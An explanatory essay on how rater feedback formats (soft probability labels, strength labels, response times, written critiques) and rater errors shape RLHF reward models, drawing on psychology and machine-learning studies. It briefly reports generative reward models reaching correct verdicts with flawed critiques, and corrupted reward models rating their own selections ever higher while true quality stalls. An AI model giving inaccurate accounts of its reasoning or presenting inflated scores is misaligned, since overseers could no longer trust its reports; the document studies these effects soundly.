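Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then asked whether each number was a good estimate or meant they didn't know. People explained 50% as "don't know" more often than other numbers. The "don't know" probabilities were also less closely related to people's age and illnesses, so they were worse measures of risk. *What can we learn from the fifties?* analysed expectations about share prices in American surveys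 from 1999 to 2001, and found that at least 65% of the 50s conveyed no information. At least 30% of the answers that its method identified as uninformative were numbers other than 50.

For a rater comparing two answers, 50% can mean that the answers are equally good or that the rater can't tell. The reward model learns a tie in both cases. If well-informed raters give A 80% on average, but 30% of raters enter 50% because they can't tell, the overall average falls to 71% and the reward margin falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

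### How the question divides the possibilities

People who know little about a question often start by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities it mentions. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that people then adjust these equal shares too little, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

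For instance, one can ask how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, or that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, put such questions to 603 Americans in a replication of an earlier study. The median answer about Sunday was 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. Participants who read part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate gave a median chance of an offer of 70% with one wording and 50% with the other. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original study. A question about share prices showed no clear effect, and neither did a choice between a sure payment and a bet.

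Feedback interfaces could produce the same bias. Suppose a rater believes there is a 60% chance that A is the best of four answers, but reports a weighted average of this belief (70%) and an even split across the available options (30%). If asked "Is A the best?", they report 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. If asked to divide 100% among the four answers, they give A 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%. The weights are invented, but they illustrate how changing the interface could change a soft label even when the rater's belief stays the same.

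### Paying people to be honest about doubt

When a question has a checkable answer, a developer can reward honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule. The best-known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the rater really believes that the probability is q, they expect to pay

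q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The rater can't change q(1 − q), which reflects their uncertainty. The other term is zero when the stated probability p equals the rater's actual belief q and positive otherwise, so raters minimize their expected penalty by answering honestly. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

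If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, raters would learn to exaggerate. A rater who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests language models using Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guesses with a one-in-four chance of being right, and reports 25%, would average 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. The one human tester was right on 70.5% of questions and scored 0.105. Had this person entered 70.5% every time, the score would have been about 0.21, so they could evidently tell which answers they knew. One tester is little evidence about people in general, but the result shows that the score rewards knowing which answers are likely to be right, as well as getting them right.

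### Preferences have no outcome to score

A Brier score works for the deposit question if the rater is stating how likely A is to be correct, because someone can look up the law. It doesn't work if the rater is stating how much better A is, because nothing will later prove that number right or wrong. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that preference data typically have no "true label", because people can legitimately disagree.

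If a rater states the probability that they would choose A again, a developer could score that prediction by asking the same question later. But the rater controls the outcome, and can get a perfect score by saying 100%, remembering their choice and repeating it. To avoid needing a true label, Liu and colleagues propose monitoring how consistent raters are with themselves. This can expose people who answer at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would also look consistent.

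An estimate of the share of people who would prefer A is easier to score, because the developer can compare it with other raters' choices. But raters then report what they think others like. Someone with unusual tastes who predicts well will report the majority's preference, and their own will be missing from the data.

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts how others will answer. Part of their reward depends on how accurate the prediction is. The rest depends on whether their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

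score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, and the average prediction for each was 50%, choosing A scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and choosing B scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, and the method relies on this. Someone who prefers A will therefore expect others to underestimate A's popularity, and will expect to score best by reporting that preference, even if they think A is the minority choice.

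Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, provided there are many respondents and they draw similar conclusions from similar opinions. Preference data fits these conditions poorly, because most pairs get only one or a few judgements. A rater can also earn a good score by honestly reporting a hasty impression, since the method rewards sincerity rather than thought.

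### What overconfidence does to the reward

A soft label s replaces the win rate in the comparison loss, so it implies a margin of log(s / (1 − s)), which is about 0.85 for a label of 0.7 and 2.20 for a label of 0.9. If raters who say 90% are right only 75% of the time, their labels imply a margin of 2.20, twice the 1.10 that calibrated labels would imply.

The effect is smaller with many raters, because some of them are confident in the wrong answer. Suppose 100 raters judge which of two answers is correct, and 75 pick the right one.

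| What each rater reports | Average label for the correct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A plain choice | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| A choice with 75% confidence | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| A choice with 90% confidence | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Overconfidence raises the margin from 0.51 to 0.85, which is still smaller than the margin implied by plain choices, because a plain choice counts as a label of 1. If a developer wants the margin to reflect how people choose, averaging statements of confidence would give the wrong margin, even if those statements were perfectly calibrated.

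The hard-easy pattern distorts margins unevenly, so a developer can't correct it by halving all the rewards, as they could if overconfidence doubled every margin. Suppose the right labels for an easy and a hard comparison are 0.95 and 0.60, but raters say 0.90 and 0.80. The easy comparison's margin should be about seven times as large as the hard one's (2.94 against 0.41). With the raters' labels, it is only 1.6 times as large (2.20 against 1.39), so the reward model would give too much weight to distinctions that raters find hard to judge.

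### Six slow raters or fifty-one quick ones

Collins and colleagues tested whether soft labels from individuals are worth collecting. They asked 248 people to classify 1,000 small photographs, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Participants chose the most probable of ten categories and gave its probability. They could do the same for a second category, and they ticked any categories they thought were definitely wrong. Participants were also told to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so the probabilities are partly predictions of other people's answers.

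Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on these soft labels, with about six people per photograph, and on an existing dataset in which about 51 people per photograph had each picked one category. The two sets of labels worked about equally well. When they trained on one person's label at a time instead of the average, the prediction error on held-out labels was 1.28 for the soft labels and 1.29 for the single-category labels.

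The soft labels required fewer raters but more time in total. Each took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain choice, so six soft labels took 192 seconds per photograph and 51 choices took about 92. Soft labels could still be worthwhile when the raters are doctors or lawyers and a developer can't find 51 of them.

The exact probabilities may have contributed little. When the researchers kept each person's top two categories but gave them equal weight, the error rose only from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of uncertainty. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting people name a second possibility, although Collins and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the probabilities help. They also warn that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. Because each photograph has a correct category, such as frog or truck, the study is better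 evidence about doubt over facts than about strength of preference.

### "Much better" and "slightly better"

When raters choose a verbal label instead of giving a number, the developer has to assign the number. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted an amount that depended on the label from the reward margin before calculating the loss, a step it later dropped. In one version, the amount was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. A pair marked "significantly better" therefore had the same loss at a margin of 3 as a plain comparison has at a margin of 0. Unlike a soft label, which pulls an excessive margin back down, this term only pushes margins up. Using it also means assuming that the steps between labels are equal and that every rater uses the words in the same way.

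*ResponseRank* assumes only that "clearly better" means a stronger preference than "slightly better" when the same person uses both labels. It sorts each rater's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The researchers tried this on MultiPref, whose raters marked each preference as slight or clear. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test of reward models, using these labels added 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Sorting comparisons by how far four annotators agreed added 3.0 points.

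Agreement between people may be a better measure than one person's own report. But the test also put the stated labels at a disadvantage. The method learns nothing from two comparisons that a rater marked with the same word, and this happened often because raters had only two words to choose from. Measuring agreement is also more expensive, because it requires four judgements of every pair.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives more direct evidence of how well strength labels predict whether people will repeat a choice. Its ten participants repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (58.6%).

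These figures can be turned into rough margins. Ignoring ties, someone who picks A with probability p on each occasion will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73.9% for "much better" then corresponds to a p of 0.85 and a margin of 1.70, and agreement of 58.6% for "slightly better" corresponds to a p of 0.71 and a margin of 0.88. The margin for "much better" is about twice as large, but neither label indicates a nearly certain choice. The samples are too small for these estimates to be reliable, since a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the two labels had the same underlying rate of agreement.

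The researchers responded by training and testing only on "much better" judgements, which left 291 of 673 preferences. This makes the data cleaner, but "slightly better" judgements still have some value. When a rater judged the same pair again, calling it a tie counted as inconsistent, so random answers would have matched less than half the time. Excluding close pairs also means that the reward model isn't trained to tell them apart.

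### Reading strength from the clock

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response time might indicate its strength without an extra question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and several related papers use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a running total of noisy evidence drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when the total reaches the boundary for either option. A larger difference in value between the options makes the drift faster.

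*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the drift equal to the reward margin and places the boundaries at +½ and −½. The chance of choosing A then follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the margin can be calculated from choices and times together:

r(A) − r(B) = (share choosing A − ½) / average response time

| Margin | Share choosing A | Average time, compared with a toss-up |
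|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 91% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 73% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 43% |
| 9.21 | 99.99% | 22% |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the average response time halves. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds response times most informative for strong preferences. When the preference between two options is weak, the choices already provide most of the information.

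Research on moral judgements gives some support for this, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer over kidney dilemmas when they departed from their usual answer. In *ResponseRank*'s simulations, a reward model trained with response times matched one trained the ordinary way while using only 61% to 83% as much data. But the method performed poorly with response times from MultiPref's real raters, even though the researchers compared times only within each rater's work and adjusted for text length. They suspect that the interface caused the problem, because raters also had to mark the strength of their preference, fill in several categories and write a justification before moving on.

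Long answers would make response times hard to interpret even in a simpler interface. Reading two 600-word answers takes five minutes at 240 words per minute, so a 10% change in reading speed adds or removes about 30 seconds, which may be longer than the decision takes. Starting the timer when raters finish reading would help, but raters often decide while they read. Hurried raters are a worse problem, because a method that treats fast choices as strong preferences would give their choices extra weight.

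## What does writing a critique demand, and do the reasons match the judgement?

A rater who writes a critique has to explain a judgement as well as report it. Suppose a rater feels that the friendly letter from the deposit example falls short. They look for a fault and notice that the letter gives the landlord no deadline for paying. Then they have to work out whether the missing deadline or the gushing tone put them off. They also have to put the fault into words and decide which other remarks to leave out. They might write, "Friendly, but it doesn't say when the money is due."

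Raters can't criticise a flaw they haven't noticed, and they miss many. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to summarise some aspect of a long text and then write a misleading version with a hard-to-detect flaw. Other people listed as many criticisms of each summary as they could, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

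Critiques are also slow to write. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired experienced annotators to judge a model's summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries and 182.5 seconds to criticise one. The critiques averaged only 20 tokens, or about 15 words, so typing can't explain most of that time. Annotators probably spent it deciding what was wrong and which fault to mention.

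The instructions asked only for the most important shortcoming. Annotators reported that this covered every important shortcoming 92% of the time, though they could only count the ones they had noticed. Coverage, meaning what a summary left out, was the subject of 77% of the critiques, and accuracy was the subject of 16%. The summaries may really have left out a lot, since they averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' own averaged 41. But omissions are also easy to name after reading the post, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often overlooked factual errors even when asked about them.

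### How text becomes a training signal

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for converting critiques into training signals, arranges them by how much of the text they keep. They range from training the model on the whole critique to reducing the critique to a single number. "It doesn't say when the money is due" and "too chatty" might both become a 3 out of 5, and the reward model would not learn that they were different complaints.

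Scheurer and colleagues kept the text by using it to guide a revision. A language model received the post, its first summary and the annotator's critique, and wrote five new versions. The same model picked the version that best dealt with the critique, and the researchers then trained another model to produce summaries like it. Human evaluators checked how much the critiques had helped:

| How the model revised its summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the critique's main point |
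|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five versions | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The critique steered the revisions, but much of the improvement came from simply asking the model to try again. A model trained on 5,000 revised summaries beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. When the researchers also trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from that model, the figure rose to 50.8%. The two kinds of feedback evidently taught the system different things. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow any critique, including a mistaken one.

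Saunders and colleagues instead trained a model to write critiques, using examples written by people. When labellers could consult eight of its critiques, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, up from 27% without them. People still wrote more helpful critiques than the model did. The models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at pointing out the flaw, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

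In more recent work, the reward model itself writes a critique. This kind of model, called a generative reward model, critiques two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually reward it only for naming the answer that people preferred, which it can do half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the right answer because of its structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

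Wang and colleagues found that 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from those of a human critique, so some may have been sound but different. They then gave reward models a bonus for matching the human critique, in addition to the reward for a correct verdict. In tests on two small models, adding the bonus worked better than rewarding the verdict alone.

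Few datasets include human critiques, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. They had 12,000 comparisons with critiques and 48,000 without. An AI model turned each human critique into a list of key points, and the researchers trained a second model to write similar lists for new pairs of answers. A third model checks how well the reward model's critique covers each list. If it gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

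q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right and omits the other two scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it misstates one of those two and omits the other, it scores 6/9 = 0.67. The reward is 0 if the verdict is wrong and 1 + λq if it is correct, where q is the critique's score and λ sets how much that score counts. Reward models trained this way did better on seven benchmarks than models trained on verdicts alone or with earlier methods that used human critiques.

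These methods treat human critiques as the standard. That makes sense for claims about the text, such as whether the letter gives a payment date, because their truth doesn't depend on what the rater was thinking. It is more doubtful for claims about how much a flaw mattered. If the tone put the rater off but the critique cites the missing date because that was easier to explain, a model trained on it will learn to reward dates rather than tone.

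### People misjudge what influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. The shoppers in their stockings experiment never gave position as a reason, and described differences in quality that didn't exist. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, learning "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. But when students explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

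Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with common-sense theories about what usually influences people. Outsiders who only hear a description of the situation often give the same explanations. A rater who writes "I preferred A because it was more accurate" may also be reporting what a good rater is supposed to care about.

People can also mistake an effect of their judgement for its cause. In a second 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, although these were much the same in both. They tended to believe that these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features seem worse. If raters do the same, they may criticise an answer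 for its confusing layout when they rejected it because they disagreed with it.

Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of a situation and so could not discover an effect that emerges only when researchers compare groups. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are paying attention to, especially while performing the task, but are less reliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did something. A rater who notices that an answer names the wrong president and rejects it probably knows why.

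### Reasons can change the verdict

Asking for reasons can also affect the judgement itself. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the students who gave reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

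Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people find some qualities easier to put into words than others. A student might write that a jam is lumpy because that is easy to say, even if lumps had little to do with how much they enjoyed it. They might then adjust their rating to match what they wrote.

People can disagree with experts and still know what they like, so in 1993 Wilson and five colleagues measured people's satisfaction with their own choices. Students could take home one of several posters, which showed either impressionist paintings or humorous pictures. Of the students who first wrote about their reasons, 36% picked a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who chose without writing. When the researchers phoned about three weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Presumably it is easier to explain why a picture of a cat is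 funny than why a Monet is beautiful.

These were small experiments about taste, and the effect depends on the person and the task. Wilson and colleagues had found earlier that analysing reasons changed people's attitudes less when they knew the subject well. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic confirmed that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but found that it made them better at estimating the length of the Amazon. If feedback on AI answers works the same way, writing critiques would help raters judge whether a legal deadline is right but make them worse at judging whether a joke is funny. Two tasks are limited evidence for this, but the pattern fits Wilson and Schooler's explanation, since people can put most of their evidence about a river's length into words.

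The order of the questions therefore matters. In the jam and poster experiments, people gave their reasons before their verdict, and giving reasons changed the verdict. A developer can prevent this by recording the choice first, but the rater may then write the critique to defend that choice.

### Defending a choice the rater didn't make

People sometimes defend a choice they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained their choice with details of the wrong face, such as earrings that the woman they had picked wasn't wearing. Johansson and Hall called this choice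 blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with human feedback on chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from the dataset Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants saw the selected answer on a new page and had to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

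Some of the justifications described the swapped answer. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to Venus. The justification page showed the other answer, and the participant praised its accurate information about the object's brightness. Other justifications fitted the original choice, as if the participant remembered it without noticing the swap. Others were vague enough to describe either answer.

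Several features of the experiment made objections less likely:

- Only explicit objections counted. If a participant criticised the swapped answer without saying that they hadn't chosen it, the AI models that coded the responses were to mark the swap as undetected.
- The justification page didn't show the two answers side by side or say whether the selected one had been A or B.
- Some pairs may have been very similar, since Wu required the wording to differ by only a little over a tenth.
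- Many participants may not have cared much which answer was better. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Eleven participants objected to the swap at least once, and nine others never objected but described it in a questionnaire at the end. Those nine may have taken it for a fault in the website, or worried that complaining would cost them their payment. The questionnaire may also have led some to think they had noticed something when they hadn't. Wu argues that noticing the swap without objecting makes no difference to a developer, who sees only what raters enter.

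The finding shows that a justification can fit an answer perfectly even though the rater preferred the other one. A developer therefore can't confirm a label by checking that the critique matches the chosen answer. That check would probably work better when raters care about the issue. Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which participants noticed a third to a half of the reversals. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because participants made their choices before the swap and normal interfaces don't swap answers.

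The experiment also leaves open a more charitable reading of the justifications. A person who sees one answer and a request to justify it will naturally read it again and look for merits. What they write may be a fair description of those merits, even if it is a poor record of why they chose. (Wu's other two experiments concern AI judges and reward models trained on swapped labels.)

### When having to give reasons helps

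The case for critiques is strongest when someone can check them. If a rater gives the deposit letter a 2, a developer can't tell whether the rater was right. If the rater writes that the legal deadline is 14 days, not 30, the developer can look it up, and the correction is useful even if the rater's real objection was to the letter's tone.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the information in human critiques is hard to replace. They tested ways of telling sound critiques from flawed ones on 49 examples they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time when it compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique, and 73% of the time without one. For GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, the figures were 73% and 27%. The test was very small, and stronger models may need less help.

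Having to support a judgement can also make it more accurate. In 2016, Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge how relevant web pages were to searches. Some also had to copy the passage that supported their judgement. Over about 10,000 judgements, the workers who supplied a passage were more reliable, and doing so took experienced workers hardly any extra time.

To copy a passage, a worker only has to find evidence on the page, whereas explaining a preference for a jam requires them to know their own mind. Looking for the passage forces the worker to read the page, and having to copy it makes evidence difficult to invent. A developer could similarly ask raters to mark the sentence that gives the wrong deadline, though it would be harder for them to mark a missing date or what makes a letter sound cold.

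Explaining can help with other tasks too. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in which people spoke while working on a task. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on their performance, but explaining or describing what they were doing improved it. Most of these tasks had right answers, unlike choosing a poster.

Psychologists have also studied whether people judge better when they expect to justify themselves to someone. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. This bias disappeared when people learned before reading that they would have to explain their verdict, but not when they learned it afterwards, because they had already interpreted the evidence. Feedback projects could therefore tell raters, before showing them the answers,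 that they will have to write a critique.

Accountability can also backfire. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger had people predict students' grades from a mix of useful and irrelevant facts. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more influenced by the irrelevant facts, perhaps because they were trying to use all the information they had. When Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999, they concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people don't know what their audience thinks. If they do know, they tend to say what the audience wants to hear. A rater who knows that reviewers dislike flattery could easily criticize an answer as flattering even when it isn't.

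### When an AI writes the critique

All this assumes that the rater wrote the critique. A chatbot can write fifteen plausible words about a summary in seconds, so a rater who would need three minutes has an incentive to use one.

OpenAI collects written feedback on a large scale. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the person wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work. One admitted using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said people were caught "all the time".

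The report rests on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. It gives no figure for how much feedback AI had written, and it doesn't specify whether the dismissed contractors had used AI for critiques, ratings or both. The clearest evidence about written feedback is an internal rule that bars reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI to write feedback or comments. The rule also bans AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. It suggests that the company's suppliers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

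In an earlier study, from 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 crowdworkers to condense summaries of medical research, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the sample was small, chatbots are good at the task, and the workers faced no threat of dismissal. The share could be much lower among closely supervised contractors, or the contractors could have become better at hiding it.

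Human-written critiques are valuable for training partly because they come from outside the model. Li and colleagues' method applies what it learns from 12,000 human critiques to 48,000 other comparisons. If a chatbot wrote some of the 12,000, the reward model would learn that chatbot's priorities and apply them to the rest, and its developers would believe those priorities came from people. Even a rater who only wants a chatbot's help with wording may adopt its content. Saunders and colleagues' labellers were free to edit the AI critiques they used, but changed only 15% of them.

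It is difficult to detect when raters use AI. The reviewers in Cox's report look for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They are not allowed to use AI detectors because the company considers them unreliable. These signs could also lead them to accuse someone who just works fast or writes that way. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, banned AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. It still acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use completely. Most signs of AI use are in the writing, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer to pick and then clicks on it leaves much less evidence.

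## What does the reward model learn from these answers?

A reward model trained on enough comparisons reproduces the pattern in raters' choices. Some of the raters' mistakes cancel out as the data grows, but others affect the model's scores.

### Random errors shrink the margins

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but each rater clicks the wrong button 15% of the time. If p is the share who prefer A and e is the error rate, the share who record a preference for A is

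p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p = 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.71

The reward margin shrinks, but A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%. The developer needs two to three times as many labels to be equally sure of this, but can collect them.

Strong preferences suffer more than weak ones:

| Raters who prefer A | Margin without errors | Margin with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
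| 55% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Here, the margin for a near-unanimous objection to dangerous advice shrinks by almost two-thirds, while the margin for a slight preference for a friendlier tone shrinks by less than a third. A reward model that has to weigh the two against each other may give the danger too little weight, even though every pair is in the right order.

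### Errors that lean one way

The feedback format can change how much weight raters give to a quality, as choosing between answers seems to do for the most prominent one. Suppose 45% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B on reflection, but 55% pick A when asked to choose. With 100 labels, the majority favors A about 82% of the time. With 1,000 labels it almost always does, so collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

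Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. If these shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like random noise, which averaging reduces. If they mostly push in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove them, even when raters work separately. Correlated errors also make the data less informative than it looks. The average of 100 labels with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 is only about as precise as the average of nine independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for such shifts but haven't yet measured any.

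Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on deliberately corrupted graded labels. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels and between 80.8% and 84.6% with labels shifted systematically, as miscalibrated raters might shift them. Randomising half the labels lowered accuracy to 75.7%. If all raters exaggerate equally, their labels can still rank the answers in the same order, but a systematic error is dangerous when it favours one kind of answer over another.

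### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random labeling error a reward model can tolerate, using the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels, then trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on the altered data.

Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the small model's average margin on test pairs (the gap between the two answers' scores), and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random errors mostly shrink the gap without reversing it.

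Smaller margins don't necessarily make a reward model worse, because if all margins halved, the model would still pick the same best answer from any set, and a developer could restore the scale by doubling the scores. The formula for random errors predicts that margins halve at an error rate of 25% for near-ties and at a somewhat lower rate for clear preferences, so the small model's result is roughly as expected. More worryingly, compared with the model trained on the original labels, the small model reversed the order of 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, and 20% when 30% were flipped.

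The scores also came to depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves no information about quality in them, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

Wu then used the small and large models' training data to compare errors on close pairs with errors on clear ones. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the model more strongly. Perhaps the model can still learn about clear cases from the remaining pairs, but not about subtle ones. Real raters would probably do less damage to close pairs, because a rater who can't tell two answers apart and guesses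 will be right about half the time, whereas Wu flipped every label in the group.

To see what happens when a system relies on the scores, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the answer it scored highest (best-of-N selection). The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. Selection raised this model's score by 0.335 when the same model chose the answers, and by about zero when the model trained on 50% flipped labels chose them. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

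The experiment can't show how many mistakes any feedback format causes, because no interface produced these errors. The data also already contained errors before the flips. Wu estimates that error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If both groups made random errors equally often, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

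### When raters answer different questions

Raters can also give a reward model conflicting answers without making any mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's identity, mood or understanding of "better". They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against all the others.

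Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Answer A is accurate but curt, B is friendly and a little less accurate, and C is friendly but vague. Sixty raters take "better" to mean more accurate and rank them A, B, C. The other forty take it to mean kinder and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
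| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the higher reward because everyone prefers it to C. B's best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is about 0.31 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. The raters who care about accuracy could also have made A win by pretending to like B least, since Borda counts are vulnerable to this kind of tactical voting.

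The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any scores, and an equal chance of comparing any two answers. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. But the example shows that the reward for one answer can depend on which other answers raters saw.

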